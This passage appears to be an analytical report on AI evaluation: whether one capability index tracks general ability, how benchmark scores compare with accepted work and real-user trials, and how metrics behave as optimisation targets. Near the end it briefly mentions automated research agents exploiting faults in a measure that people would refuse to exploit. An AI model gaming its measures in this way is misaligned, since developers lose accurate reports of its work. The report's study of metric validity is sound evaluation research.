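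## Whether one number can track general capability

Even a carefully constructed index may not measure general capability. Psychologists use the term construct validity for how well a measurement captures the property its users think it measures. A construct is a property nobody can observe directly, such as openness to experience in people or mathematical reasoning in language models.

Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, sets out two requirements. Measurements of the same construct should correlate with each other (convergent validity), and they should correlate more strongly with each other than with measurements of other constructs (discriminant validity). If models that score high on one mathematics benchmark also score high on another, that is convergent evidence for a mathematical ability. But if those scores correlate just as strongly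 with scores on a geography quiz, the data don't support treating mathematical ability as separate.

A test of whether an index measures general capability should contrast it with other things that could raise scores on all tests, such as a model's size, its release date, or how much it practised on similar tasks. Skills can't serve as the contrast, because a general index should agree with tests of every useful skill.

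The case for a single number has four premises:

1. Models that do well on one test tend to do well on others.
2. One underlying factor explains this agreement.
3. That factor is general capability.
4. It remains general capability when developers aim at the number.

Someone who only wants to summarise past results can stop after the first two. A developer that wants an optimisation target needs all four.

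### Scores on different tests rise together

In 1904, the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and attributed this to a single general ability, *g*. Language models show the same pattern. In 2024, David Ilić and Gilles Gignac examined 591 open models on 12 tests and found a mean correlation of 0.73 between tests. They had started with 3,862 models and removed redundant ones to avoid counting much the same result many times. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) found that the 28 correlations among eight benchmarks were all positive, from 0.42 to 0.96.

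Epoch AI found a median correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories. The correlation is higher within categories, as discriminant validity requires, but only slightly.

Correlations between test scores depend on which models are in the sample. Suppose each score is the sum of general ability and a part specific to that test, which has a standard deviation of 1. If the sample runs from very weak to very strong models, so that general ability has a standard deviation of 2, two tests correlate at 0.8. If the sample contains only similar models, and general ability has a standard deviation of 0.5, the same two tests correlate at 0.2. A developer choosing between two versions of its next model is comparing similar models, so it can't rely on the high correlations from public leaderboards.

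### Why studies find one, three or eight factors

Researchers look for underlying factors in the table of correlations. One common method, principal component analysis, scales each test to a variance of 1 and finds the weighted sum of scores that varies most between models. The variance of that sum is the first eigenvalue. The method then finds the sum that captures the most remaining variation, and so on. If every pair of *p* tests has correlation *r*, the first eigenvalue is 1 + (*p* − 1)*r*.

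Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, analysed 12 benchmarks with a mean correlation of 0.79. If every pair of benchmarks had exactly that correlation, the first eigenvalue would be about 9.7. The actual value was 9.53, or 79.4% of the total variance of 12. The first component's large share therefore adds little information beyond the average correlation. To judge whether one factor is enough, a researcher has to examine what remains after the first component is removed.

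Researchers use several rules to decide which of the remaining factors to keep. Kaiser's rule keeps every factor with an eigenvalue above 1, which is the variance of a single test. Parallel analysis keeps a factor only if its eigenvalue is larger than random data with the same number of models and tests would usually produce. Other rules add factors until they explain a chosen share of the variance. In Zhu's data, the second eigenvalue was 0.91, below both Kaiser's limit and the 1.57 that parallel analysis required, so both rules kept one factor. A criterion based on how well the factor model fits the data selected four.

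The number of tests also matters. The table applies Epoch AI's two median correlations to an invented set of benchmarks from two categories.

| Tests in each category | First component's share | Second eigenvalue | Factors under Kaiser's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 79% | 0.43 | 1 |
| 5 | 76% | 0.76 | 1 |
| 10 | 75% | 1.31 | 2 |

The relation between the categories is the same in every row, but the larger set of tests produces a second factor. A larger sample has a similar effect under parallel analysis, because chance correlations shrink as the sample grows. With ten tests in each category, parallel analysis would keep one factor in a sample of 100 models and two in a sample of 4,000.

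This helps to explain why published counts of factors differ so much. Zhu kept one factor with 96 models. Kearns used parallel analysis on 4,395 models and 19 groups of questions and kept five. Maimon and colleagues (2026) found eight factors in 60 models and 44 benchmarks, using Kaiser's rule and a threshold for total variance. Burnell and colleagues (2023) found three in 29 models and 27 tasks, which they called language modelling, reasoning and comprehension. Their model fit the data poorly by the usual standards, as they expected with such a small sample. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, report a single general factor across 156 models and ten benchmarks.

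Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes a small second component in the data behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. The first component captured about half of the variance, and its substantial benchmark weights were all positive. The second, which was borderline by parallel analysis, was high for models that did well at agentic tasks but badly at vision and very hard mathematics. The five models with the highest values were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five with the lowest were all from OpenAI. This fits Anthropic's known focus on agentic coding, so the second component is probably more than noise.

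One number therefore summarises a broad set of scores well, although it leaves out some real differences. The number of factors depends on more than the models themselves, so finding three or eight factors doesn't show that models have that many separate abilities.

### Whether the factor is only model size

Even a clear single factor in test scores might not be general capability. Larger models do better on almost every test, so scores would rise together even if the tests had nothing in common except that more parameters help.

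Kearns tested this on the Open LLM Leaderboard's results for open models, using 19 groups of questions from BIG-Bench Hard on tasks such as detecting sarcasm and tracking objects as they change places. For each group, Kearns fitted an S-shaped curve that predicted a model's score from its number of parameters. Subtracting these predictions from the scores lowered the mean correlation between groups from 0.64 to 0.48.

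If size explains a share *s* of the variation in each score, a correlation of *r* should fall to about (*r* − *s*)/(1 − *s*) after controlling for size. A fall from 0.64 to 0.48 implies *s* is about 0.3. This is plausible, since the curves for individual groups explained between 12% and 52% of the variation.

Kearns also ran a standard factor analysis, which separates the variation that tests share from the variation specific to each. One factor accounted for 72% of the shared variance, and model size explained 47% of the differences between models on that factor. Kearns concludes that the general factor is best understood as a proxy for size. In Kearns's preferred model, which lets size influence the capabilities and uses an S-shaped relation between capability and test score, the two largest factors account for only 41% and 36%.

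That drop from 72% to 41% is weaker evidence than it looks. When Kearns used the S-shaped relation but left size out, the two largest factors accounted for 41% and 37%, almost the same as with size included. So the dominant factor split because of the change in how scores relate to capability. The preferred model also predicted held-out groups of questions with a lower average error than a rival method (1.16 against 1.47), but a difference that large could easily be chance (*p* = 0.64).

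A correlation with size doesn't by itself make the factor invalid. If extra parameters make models more capable, any valid measure of capability will rise with size, just as children's vocabulary scores rise with age. For a developer, it matters more whether test scores add anything to the parameter count, which it already knows before training. The remaining correlation of 0.48 suggests that they do.

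### Whether the factor is only release date

Leading developers rarely publish parameter counts for their current models, so Zhu used release date instead. The data came from the Artificial Analysis leaderboard as of 6 July 2026. After excluding sparsely tested models, Zhu had 421 configurations, each a model with a particular reasoning setting, and 12 benchmarks. The main results use only the 96 configurations with scores on all 12.

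Zhu calls four of the benchmarks economic because they imitate paid or multi-step work. They are GDPval (a test of paid professional tasks), one version of Terminal-Bench, and two tests of using tools for customer service or similar work. Zhu set four hypotheses and their thresholds before the analysis.

| Hypothesis | Threshold | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One factor dominates | Over 50% of common variance | 74.5% |
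| That factor follows release date | Date explains at least 30% of it, and removing date lowers its share by at least 15 points | 50.5%, but a fall of only 14.9 points |
| The economic benchmarks have a factor of their own | A separate factor remains after removing date | Not found |
| Several factors predict economic scores better than one index | Clear improvement overall and on most of the four benchmarks | Yes with linear methods, no with tree-based methods |

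The 74.5% comes from a three-factor analysis, because a single factor would account for all of the common variance by definition. To remove the effect of date, Zhu fitted a straight line to each benchmark's scores over time and repeated the analysis on the differences from that line. The first factor's share fell to 59.6%. The 95% interval for the fall runs from −5.3 to +32.7 points, so date may account for none of the factor's dominance or for a large part of it. When Zhu kept only one configuration of each base model, which left 89 models, the fall was 24.1 points.

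Krakauer made a similar adjustment on 19 models with complete results on five benchmarks. Removing the trend over time lowered the first component's share from 90% to 77%, and all ten correlations between benchmarks stayed positive.

As Zhu acknowledges, neither adjustment can separate real progress from the passage of time. Newer models have better training methods, more data and more post-training, and release date is a proxy for all of these. What remains after the adjustment is still useful because it shows that benchmarks tend to rank models from the same period similarly. For the same reason, Zhu advises buyers to compare models released at about the same time.

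### Whether tests of paid work measure something else

Zhu's last two hypotheses concern whether a developer that already has a general index needs separate tests of economic work. The results seem to conflict, because the economic benchmarks did not form their own factor, yet several factors predicted their scores better than one index did.

For the prediction test, Zhu left out one benchmark at a time and predicted its scores from the other 11, using either their average or three factors. Zhu always estimated the factors from one group of models and tested the predictions on another, so the scores being predicted couldn't influence the estimates.

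The plain average explained 77% of the variation in the economic scores, and three factors explained 81%. Using three factors reduced the typical error from 0.47 to 0.43 standard deviations. This gain is small but clearer than the gain for date, since the mean squared error fell by 0.037, with a 95% interval from 0.019 to 0.055. The improvement was clear on three of the four economic benchmarks.

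However, the result depends on the prediction method. With two methods based on decision trees, three factors gave worse predictions than the average did on all four benchmarks, and the increases in squared error (0.18 and 0.23) were several times larger than the linear methods' gain. Zhu gives more weight to the linear methods because they predicted better overall, which is reasonable with only 96 cases, but the original plan didn't specify which method to rely on.

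The gain also isn't specific to economic work. Three factors improved the linear predictions for the other eight benchmarks by slightly more, 0.048 on average. The results therefore suggest that one index misses some general structure in the scores, but they don't show that paid work needs a separate ability. When predicting an economic benchmark, Zhu always kept the other three as predictors. Leaving out all four together would be a stricter test.

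When Zhu forced the analysis to produce three factors, all four economic benchmarks loaded mainly on one of them. So did a harder version of Terminal-Bench, which Zhu had classed as scientific coding, and AA-Omniscience, a test of factual accuracy. "Economic" therefore seems too narrow a name for this factor.

The first factor on its own explained only 11% of the variation in the economic scores, far less than the plain average did. Zhu notes that the data don't firmly determine the direction of that factor, so a more sophisticated calculation doesn't necessarily give a better index.

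### Whether generality is declining

Krakauer argues that the general factor rose and has since fallen. On four benchmarks, the first component's share was 92% among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, 80% among those from April to September 2024, and 64% among later ones. In Krakauer's account, developers all started by training larger models on more text, so their models improved on everything together. Developers then began to specialise through step-by-step reasoning, tools and code training, and their models' strengths diverged.

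This is plausible, and Epoch AI's second component also suggests some specialisation. But the figures come from groups of eight, seven and four models. If four models took four unrelated tests, the first component would still account for roughly 60% of the variance on average, so the 64% is very weak evidence. Krakauer accepts that the last group is too small for a statistical test. The first component's share on five benchmarks fell from 92% to 77%, with seven models in each period, and parallel analysis still found no second factor.

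Another possible cause is that models approach the maximum score on the tests, where noise hides the real differences between them. This lowers the correlations with other tests even if nobody specialises.

After removing the general factor, Krakauer also found that seven of the ten remaining correlations between benchmarks were negative, with an average of −0.24. Krakauer interprets this as a hidden trade-off, in which one ability improves at the expense of another. But removing the general factor itself pushes the remaining correlations towards negative values. If five benchmarks all correlate equally with each other, the remaining correlations are exactly −1/4 even with no trade-off, so the average of −0.24 is close to what the calculation produces by itself.

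The remaining correlation was +0.59 between competition mathematics and advanced science, and +0.53 between school mathematics and programming. These pairings could reflect a real distinction between long reasoning and routine execution, but the evidence comes from only 19 models.

Krakauer separates two meanings of general intelligence, and both apply to an index of capability. The statistical meaning is that scores rise together, so one number can summarise them. The causal meaning is that a single ability produces the scores. Psychologists who doubt the causal claim can accept the statistical one, because tests that draw on many overlapping skills would also correlate.

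### Replacing one axis with several

A developer could report several numbers if one loses information. Ruan and colleagues (2024) reduced 77 models' scores on seven benchmarks to three components, which explained about 97% of the variance. The first component alone explained about 80%, so the other two added relatively little to the description of the original scores. The researchers also used the components to predict results on harder tasks, some of which had seemed to improve unpredictably with scale.

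Kearns's preferred model has three main factors. One rises early as AI models grow and covers simple counting and parsing, another covers tasks such as sarcasm and judgements about causes, and the third appears mostly in the largest models and covers tasks with many steps. Kearns chose these descriptions after seeing which tasks each factor affected and didn't test them on new data. Ilić and Gignac began instead with categories from a theory of human abilities. Those categories didn't fit the data acceptably, so they settled on a general factor and a second factor for reading, writing and specialist knowledge.

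Haznitrama and colleagues adapted three psychological tests for language models instead of starting from existing scores. The tests involve completing abstract patterns, searching boxes for hidden tokens, and sorting cards by a rule that changes without notice. Results correlated positively with standard benchmarks, but the tests also seemed to measure something different. In one comparison on the box task, GPT-5 scored 0.63 with images alone and 0.99 with images and text. An average of the two scores would hide the weakness with images, which matters to anyone who needs a model to work from them.

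A profile of several scores is better for finding such weaknesses, but developers still have to weight the scores. If one candidate model is better at coding and another at mathematics, they have to decide how much each skill matters. A profile lets them make that decision openly and use different weights for different customers.

### When every laboratory trains for the same tests

The evidence so far comes from scores that developers produced without using the index as a target. Making it a target would change how developers produce scores, which might still correlate, but for a different reason.

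Epoch AI describes two extreme possibilities. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so a developer that improves it improves everything. In a "contingent" world, each ability needs its own training, but developers work on all of them because customers want many abilities. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds. Epoch AI sees its second component as slight evidence for the contingent world and developers' heavy spending on specialised training tasks as somewhat stronger evidence, though neither rules out substantial transfer between tasks.

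The factor could grow stronger as it becomes less valid. Suppose an index averages 12 tests. Each score is the sum of a model's general ability and a part specific to the test, each with a variance of 1 across models. Every laboratory then starts training on tasks like those in all 12 tests, some with much more effort than others. This training raises all of a model's scores by the same amount. That amount differs between models, with a variance of 2, and is unrelated to their general ability. The training doesn't improve performance on any other task.

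| | Before the training | After it |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between any two of the 12 tests | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| First component's share of the variance | 54% | 77% |
| Correlation of the index with general ability | 0.96 | 0.57 |
| Correlation of the index with a test nobody trained for | 0.68 | 0.40 |

The general factor now mostly measures how hard each laboratory trained for the tests, but a researcher who saw only the 12 tests would conclude that the factor had become stronger. The effect depends on laboratories training unequally, because equal training would raise all scores by the same amount and leave the correlations unchanged.

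Training can also lower the correlations between tests. If each laboratory concentrates on different tests, and this adds the same variance but independently for each test, the correlation between tests falls from 0.50 to 0.25. The rise and fall that Krakauer describes could therefore reflect changes in how developers divide their effort, even if abilities depend on each other as much as before.

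### Data that would tell practice from generality

Researchers can't distinguish shared practice from general ability using the 12 tests alone, since both raise all the scores together. They also need results from a test the practice didn't cover. Epoch AI suggests finding an uncontaminated benchmark of something unusual and checking whether its scores follow the general factor. In the worked example, such a test's correlation with the index falls from 0.68 to 0.40. Detecting a fall of this size with one such test would take at least 50 models from each period, or fewer with several such tests.

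It is hard to know what is unusual for a model, because developers seldom disclose their training data. Epoch AI also suspects that benchmarks attract the most attention when the best models do badly on them. If so, the tests that stay in use would look less related to general capability than a fair selection would. The psychological tests that Haznitrama and colleagues adapted are a partial example of unusual tests. They differ from most AI benchmarks and still correlate with general capability, but they are well known, and the experiments covered only ten models.

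In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, rankings on different benchmarks agreed more closely after the models had equal practice. This is some evidence that the shared factor reflects general capability, but it doesn't show that the factor extends to work unlike any of the benchmarks.

The most informative data would come from deliberately changing how models are trained. A developer could take several copies of one model, train each on a different kind of task, and test them all on tasks left out of the training. If general capability is deep, training on code would also improve skills such as legal analysis and planning, whereas if it is contingent, only the code scores would rise. Outsiders can't easily run this experiment on commercial models, but developers already make many such changes and could record the results.

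### What each kind of evidence justifies

The uses of an index differ in the evidence they need.

| Evidence | What to check | Use it can justify |
|---|---|---|
| Structural | Scores correlate, and few factors explain the correlations | Summarising a particular group of models |
| Predictive | The index forecasts scores on a benchmark left out of it | Estimating a missing score or dropping a redundant test |
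| External | The index forecasts results outside benchmarks, such as accepted work | Choosing between finished models for that kind of work |
| Under pressure | Changes that raise the index also raise results nobody trained for | Using the index as an optimisation target |

Structural evidence is the most common because it needs only a table of scores. Zhu recommends that anyone proposing a new benchmark also run a predictive test of whether several factors predict its scores better than one average does. By this test, a benchmark can add information even if it doesn't form a factor of its own. But both tests use only leaderboard scores, so neither can show that a model with a higher score does better work.

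A large part of the case for *g* in people is that it predicts outcomes outside the tests: school achievement, job performance and health. There is much less evidence of this kind for AI indices. Wan and colleagues (2026) compared how well occupation-specific and general benchmarks predict GDPval scores, and the occupation-specific ones predicted them at least as well in most comparisons. But the study used only ten models, and GDPval is itself a benchmark.

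Many benchmarks are published without evidence that they measure what they are meant to measure. Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 benchmarks in 2025 and found that 53.4% presented some evidence of construct validity, while 16.0% reported uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing models. An index built from such benchmarks may still be valid, but a developer who wants to use it as a target will probably have to collect evidence from outside the benchmarks and evidence that the index stays valid under optimisation.

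## Results in real use as targets

The most direct evidence from outside the benchmarks is what people achieve with a model. Reiter argues in *Do LLMs cheat on benchmarks* that models can solve benchmarks in ways that don't predict how useful the models are, and sees no alternative to measuring their effects on actual users. A developer who agrees could try to choose between models by users' results instead of proxies.

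### Simulated work

Two benchmarks approximate real use by testing models on work that professionals have already done. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) covers 44 occupations that consist mostly of computer work and account for a large share of American wages. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience turned their own work into tasks, each with a request, any files needed and a finished product. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) consists mostly of past projects bought from freelancers, with their briefs and files.

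| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 1,320 tasks, with expert grading on 220 | 240 projects |
| Average time for a professional | 7 hours | 28.9 hours |
| Judges | Experts in the same occupation, who see unlabelled work | Three trained evaluators per project |
| Success | At least as good as the professional's work | Meets the brief as well as the freelancer's work, so that a reasonable client would accept it |
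| Best score at launch, October 2025 | 47.6% (Claude Opus 4.1) | 2.5% (Manus, an AI agent) |

Both scores are a year old and don't show how later models would do. The gap between them is still informative because it came mostly from the choice of tasks. GDPval's tasks are shorter, and their prompts contain all the context. Many projects in the Remote Labor Index require video, audio, 3D models or architectural drawings. Evaluators found poor quality in 45.6% of the AI agents' work, missing parts in 35.7% and corrupted files in 17.6%.

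Neither benchmark would be easy to use as a target. Manus's 2.5% is six projects out of 240. Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed five each and GPT-5 completed four, so a single project could change the ranking. Weighting projects by price also changes the ranking, since GPT-5's four projects were worth $1,180 and Grok 4's five were worth $858. Mazeika and colleagues therefore also had evaluators compare the agents' work in pairs, which shows progress on projects that no agent can finish.

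GDPval is more sensitive but takes far more expert time. Each comparison took over an hour on average, and Patwardhan and colleagues collected nine per task for each model. For 220 tasks, that is about 2,000 hours per model if the experts make each comparison separately. OpenAI also built an automatic grader, which agreed with the experts 66% of the time, compared with 71% agreement between experts. A developer that used this grader every day would again be optimising a learned proxy for human judgement.

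Evaluators in the Remote Labor Index agreed 94.4% of the time, which is weak evidence that they judge work consistently, because two evaluators who each accepted 2.5% of the work at random would agree 95% of the time. Their agreement rate will be more informative when agents produce more borderline work.

Both benchmarks also omit much of what a job involves. In GDPval, the model can't ask what the client meant, and its performance fell when the researchers gave it less context. The Remote Labor Index excludes projects that need a team or a conversation with the client.

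### Tests passed and work accepted

Automated tests run in seconds, so most coding benchmarks count a task as solved when the tests pass. But a software project needs code that its maintainers, who decide which changes to adopt, will accept. METR (2026) measured the difference on SWE-bench Verified. Four maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects reviewed 296 solutions by five models, the newest being Claude Sonnet 4.5. They didn't know whether a person or a model had written each solution.

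The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written solutions that the projects had adopted, and accepted only 68% of them. METR treats this as the best achievable rate, so a model whose solutions the maintainers accept for 34% of problems gets an adjusted score of 50%.

On this scale, the acceptance rate averaged 24 percentage points below the test score, with a standard error of 2.7 points. Even after the adjustment, maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the solutions that passed the tests. Some of the rejected solutions didn't fix the problem or broke other code, and others were badly written or ignored the project's standards.

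The differences between successive models matter more to a developer than the average gap. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests on 51 of 95 problems and Claude Opus 4 on 60, but acceptance hardly rose because many of the additional solutions had poor code quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed on only three more problems than Opus 4, and its main improvement was in code quality. A team that relied on the tests would have overestimated the improvement from 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4 and underestimated that from Opus 4 to Sonnet 4.5.

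METR found weaker evidence that acceptance was also rising more slowly than test scores, by 9.6 points a year. The difference shrank to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1, when METR included only models that were the best available at release.

METR does not conclude that the models were incapable of acceptable work. Each model had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human developers usually revise their solutions after review. The problems were also small, with human solutions averaging 17 changed lines. METR's *Research Update* (2025) used 18 tasks whose solutions averaged over 500 lines, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests 38% of the time (± 19 percentage points). After checking the code for missing documentation, inadequate tests and other faults that would keep a project from adopting it, METR again concluded that scoring by tests overestimates capability.

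### Trials with real users

Accepted work is only part of the outcome, because a person may spend longer getting it from a model than writing it alone. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) tested this with 16 developers who had worked on their projects for five years on average. The developers listed 246 tasks they already planned to do, and the researchers randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI.

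Listing the tasks first was important because AI can raise the counts used in earlier field studies without more work getting done. Those studies counted lines of code or pull requests (proposed sets of changes that colleagues review), and AI may write longer code or lead developers to split one task into several.

| Effect of AI on the time a task takes | Change |
|---|---|
| Developers' forecast | −24% |
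| Forecast by machine-learning experts | −38% |
| Forecast by economists | −39% |
| Developers' own estimate afterwards | −20% |
| Measured | +19% |

The 95% interval for the measured slowdown runs from 2% to 39%. The result applies to early-2025 tools in large, mature projects that the developers knew very well. The developers' misjudgement has wider implications, because they still believed after finishing the work that AI had saved them time. A survey of satisfied users would therefore have wrongly indicated a speedup.

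In a later survey by METR (2026), workers estimated that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026. METR doubts that the gains were this large, partly because its own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, gave the lowest estimates of any group.

The trial was hard to repeat. The follow-up that METR (2026) started in August 2025 included ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. Tasks took the returning developers 18% less time with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more) and the new ones 4% less (15% less to 9% more). METR considers this very weak evidence about the size of the effect. Some developers refused to join because they didn't want to work without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants withheld tasks that they wanted to do with AI. Lower pay, $50 an hour instead of $150, probably made this worse. Some participants also worked on a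 second task while an AI agent handled the first, which made their recorded times unreliable. METR believes the true speedup is probably larger than measured.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models, which were outperforming experts on written biology benchmarks, also helped beginners work in a physical laboratory. The trial randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the leading models of mid-2025. Over eight weeks, the participants attempted five tasks that together represent the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence.

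Four of the 77 people with language models (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The ratio of the two success rates is 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with the models greatly reducing the success rate or more than doubling it. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%. At the rates they observed, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

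Other results suggest a modest benefit. Of the people with AI models, 68.8% succeeded in growing cells, compared with 55.3% of those without (*p* = 0.059). People with models also got further through 21 of the 22 tracked steps. Using a statistical model chosen after seeing the data, the researchers pooled all five tasks and estimated a 1.4-fold improvement on a typical task, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

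The models did well on written tests, but this was a poor guide to how much they helped these users. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Participants may not have known what to ask or when an answer was wrong. Experienced biologists might have benefited more, so an outcome measure always describes a model as used by a particular group of people.

### When output becomes the target

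Companies already use staff output as a target for AI adoption. In June 2025, the technology chief of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their productivity, measured by merged pull requests per engineer, within twelve months. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers at the company from January 2024 to April 2026.

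The company reached its target in the tenth month. He and colleagues found evidence against the concern that engineers had split their work into smaller pieces. Output rose when each developer began to use AI and continued to rise with use, but it barely changed at the announcement. The typical pull request became larger. New features and bug fixes increased more than routine work, and extra working days explained at most a fifth of the gain.

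| Measure | Before the mandate | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Median lines changed per pull request | 35 | 61 |
| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Share with automated review | 19% | 84% |

The last three rows show changes that the target didn't measure. Each reviewer handled twice as many pull requests, and most of the additional human reviews were approvals without comment. The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat, which is some reassurance about quality, but many defects don't lead to a reversal. Nobody measured the new code's value. Bug fixes grew fastest, and He and colleagues couldn't tell whether these repaired old faults or faults in the new AI-written code.

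The engineers seem to have produced more code without cheating on the metric, but the metric left out the burden on reviewers and the value to customers. Other data are less reassuring about quality. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of the research, reports that the analytics company Faros AI found in a panel of 22,000 developers that review time, bugs per developer and incidents per pull request had all grown several times faster than individual output. Faros sells software for measuring engineering work, so its figures need independent confirmation.

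*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) covers both the code developers write and the use of the resulting software, with data on more than 100,000 developers. Commits, which are saved changes to code, rose by 40% with tools that complete lines, by 140% once developers also had interactive agents, and by 180% with agents that work autonomously. The 180% increase came with a 50% increase in projects and a 30% increase in releases. Across four app marketplaces, the number of new apps rose moderately, but total usage didn't rise.

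Their explanation is that people still have to do other parts of the work, such as deciding what to build and checking it. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort, which means that more of one is a poor replacement for the other. A standard production formula with this elasticity is

output = (½*A*⁻³ + ½*H*⁻³)^(−1/3)

where *A* is the work that AI speeds up, *H* is the remaining human work, and the equal weights are only for illustration. If *A* rises from 1 to 2.8, a 180% increase, and *H* stays at 1, output rises by 24%. Even if *A* becomes infinite, output rises by only 26%. In such a case, a developer that chose models by the number of commits would keep seeing large gains long after they had stopped producing more finished software.

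The share of code that AI writes is an even weaker guide to results. *Data from: Who is using AI to code?* (2026) estimates from over 30 million commits that AI wrote 29% of new Python functions in the United States, and that this raised developers' quarterly output by 3.6%.

### Revenue and user numbers

A company that sells AI models can also measure its revenue. Revenue covers uses that no benchmark designer thought of, and it reflects speed and reliability as well as skill. It is harder to inflate than a vote or a rating because customers have to pay. If many customers switch to a rival at the same price after trying both, the rival probably does their work better.

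Revenue also depends on the product and its price, so it can change a lot while capability stays the same. Suppose a company charges $10 per million tokens and a typical job uses 100,000 tokens. If a new model needs 200,000 tokens for the same job, revenue per job doubles from $1 to $2, provided that customers stay. A team rewarded for revenue would have little reason to reduce the token use. Under a flat monthly fee, the incentive reverses, and the company profits most from customers who hardly use the model.

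At the company that He and colleagues studied, spending grew much faster than results. Between July 2025 and April 2026, its monthly spending on Anthropic's Claude Code rose about twentyfold, from $42 to $856 for each developer who submitted code, while pull requests per developer rose about 1.7-fold. The extra spending may have been worthwhile, but the seller's revenue from this customer greatly overstates the growth in what its developers produced.

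User numbers have similar faults. Advertising, free trials and placement inside other software bring in users. Employers can also require staff to use AI. According to He and colleagues, Shopify made effective use of AI a basic expectation of every employee, and Coinbase dismissed engineers who didn't adopt AI tools. Such users count as adopters whether or not the tools help them.

Habit can also keep people using a product. One participant in METR's follow-up compared working without AI to walking across a city after getting used to taking an Uber. That may reflect a large real benefit, but developers in the 2025 trial also believed AI was helping them while they worked more slowly. Subscription renewals would not distinguish a real benefit from a mistaken belief in one.

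### Why real results work better as a check

Some of these problems come from choosing the wrong outcome, and a developer could avoid them by choosing a better one, such as whether customers still use the software after six months. The others are harder to avoid.

The most obvious drawback of targeting results in real use is delay. At the company with the mandate, the gain from adopting AI was about 1.5-fold after three months and 2-fold after nine, because its developers kept getting better at using the tools. An AI developer that judged a model after one quarter would have seen only half of its eventual effect, and by then a newer model might have replaced it.

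Confounding can be worse. He and colleagues tried to estimate how much each of three Anthropic models, released between September 2025 and February 2026, had contributed. As a check, they added an imaginary release in August 2025, and it seemed to help as much as the real ones. Even with 28 months of data and almost 200,000 pull requests, they couldn't show which model was best, because each release coincided with rising use across the whole company.

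Detecting an improvement also takes a very large sample when successes are rare. In the biology trial, about 6.6% of people succeeded without language models. To have an 80% chance of detecting a useful rise, to 10%, researchers would need about 1,000 people in each group. The trial had 153 people in total and compared only two conditions, and it still took more than 20,000 hours of participants' time.

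A developer can't run a trial for every daily choice, but it can run one occasionally to check whether its cheaper measures still track the result. METR's comparison of test scores with maintainers' reviews needed only four reviewers to show that the scores missed code quality. A developer can then add code quality to its daily tests and repeat the comparison on later models.

### Companies that train on usage data

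Some companies nevertheless use results from real users as a training target. Cursor, which makes a code editor, announced in September 2025 that it was training its code-completion model by reinforcement learning on whether users accepted its suggestions. It reported that the new model made fewer suggestions and that users accepted a larger share of them.

Most of the objections above don't apply here. Enormous numbers of users accept or reject suggestions within seconds. The company can assign users to models at random, which removes the confounding that He and colleagues could not remove. If users accept about 30% of suggestions and each of two models makes 100,000 independent ones, the standard error of the difference in acceptance is about 0.2 percentage points. A developer could detect an improvement of half a percentage point in a day.

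However, acceptance, which the company can observe within seconds, is also a proxy. Suppose a model makes 100 suggestions and users accept 30. If the model withholds the 50 with the lowest confidence scores, and users would have accepted 5 of those, the acceptance rate rises from 30% to 50%. Users face fewer interruptions but get five fewer useful suggestions, and nobody yet knows whether the accepted code works. The thumbs-up ratings in the GPT-4o update had the same weakness.

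Results in real use can therefore serve as a daily target for small decisions that people can judge at once, such as whether a completed line is the one they meant to type. For larger tasks, the company could keep the same random groups of users and check months later how much of the accepted code remains, how many faults it caused and how long reviewers spent on it. If the model with the higher acceptance rate does no better on these measures, its acceptance rate is no longer a good reason to choose it.

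## Targets for automated AI research

An AI agent that runs its own experiments needs a target it can measure without waiting for people, so it usually works towards a test score, a loss or a running time rather than results in real use. Human researchers use the same measures, but agents let a developer try far more options against them. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, paid human researchers $150 an hour, while running the model behind an agent cost about $4 an hour. An agent may also study which questions it got wrong and find faults in a measure that people would overlook or refuse to exploit.

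### From 100 candidates to 10,000

In the earlier example, searching 10,000 candidates instead of 100 raised the winner's true value by only about 0.9, while the gap between its score and its true value grew from about 1.8 to 2.7.

The developer could instead use some of those 10,000 tests to measure the same candidates again. Averaging ten independent tests reduces the variance of the error from 1 to 0.1.

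| Candidates | Tests of each | Winner's average score | Winner's true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 | 5.4 | 2.7 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 3.4 | 3.1 |
| 100 | 100 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

Trying a tenth as many candidates and testing each ten times gives a better winner, with a score much closer to its true value.

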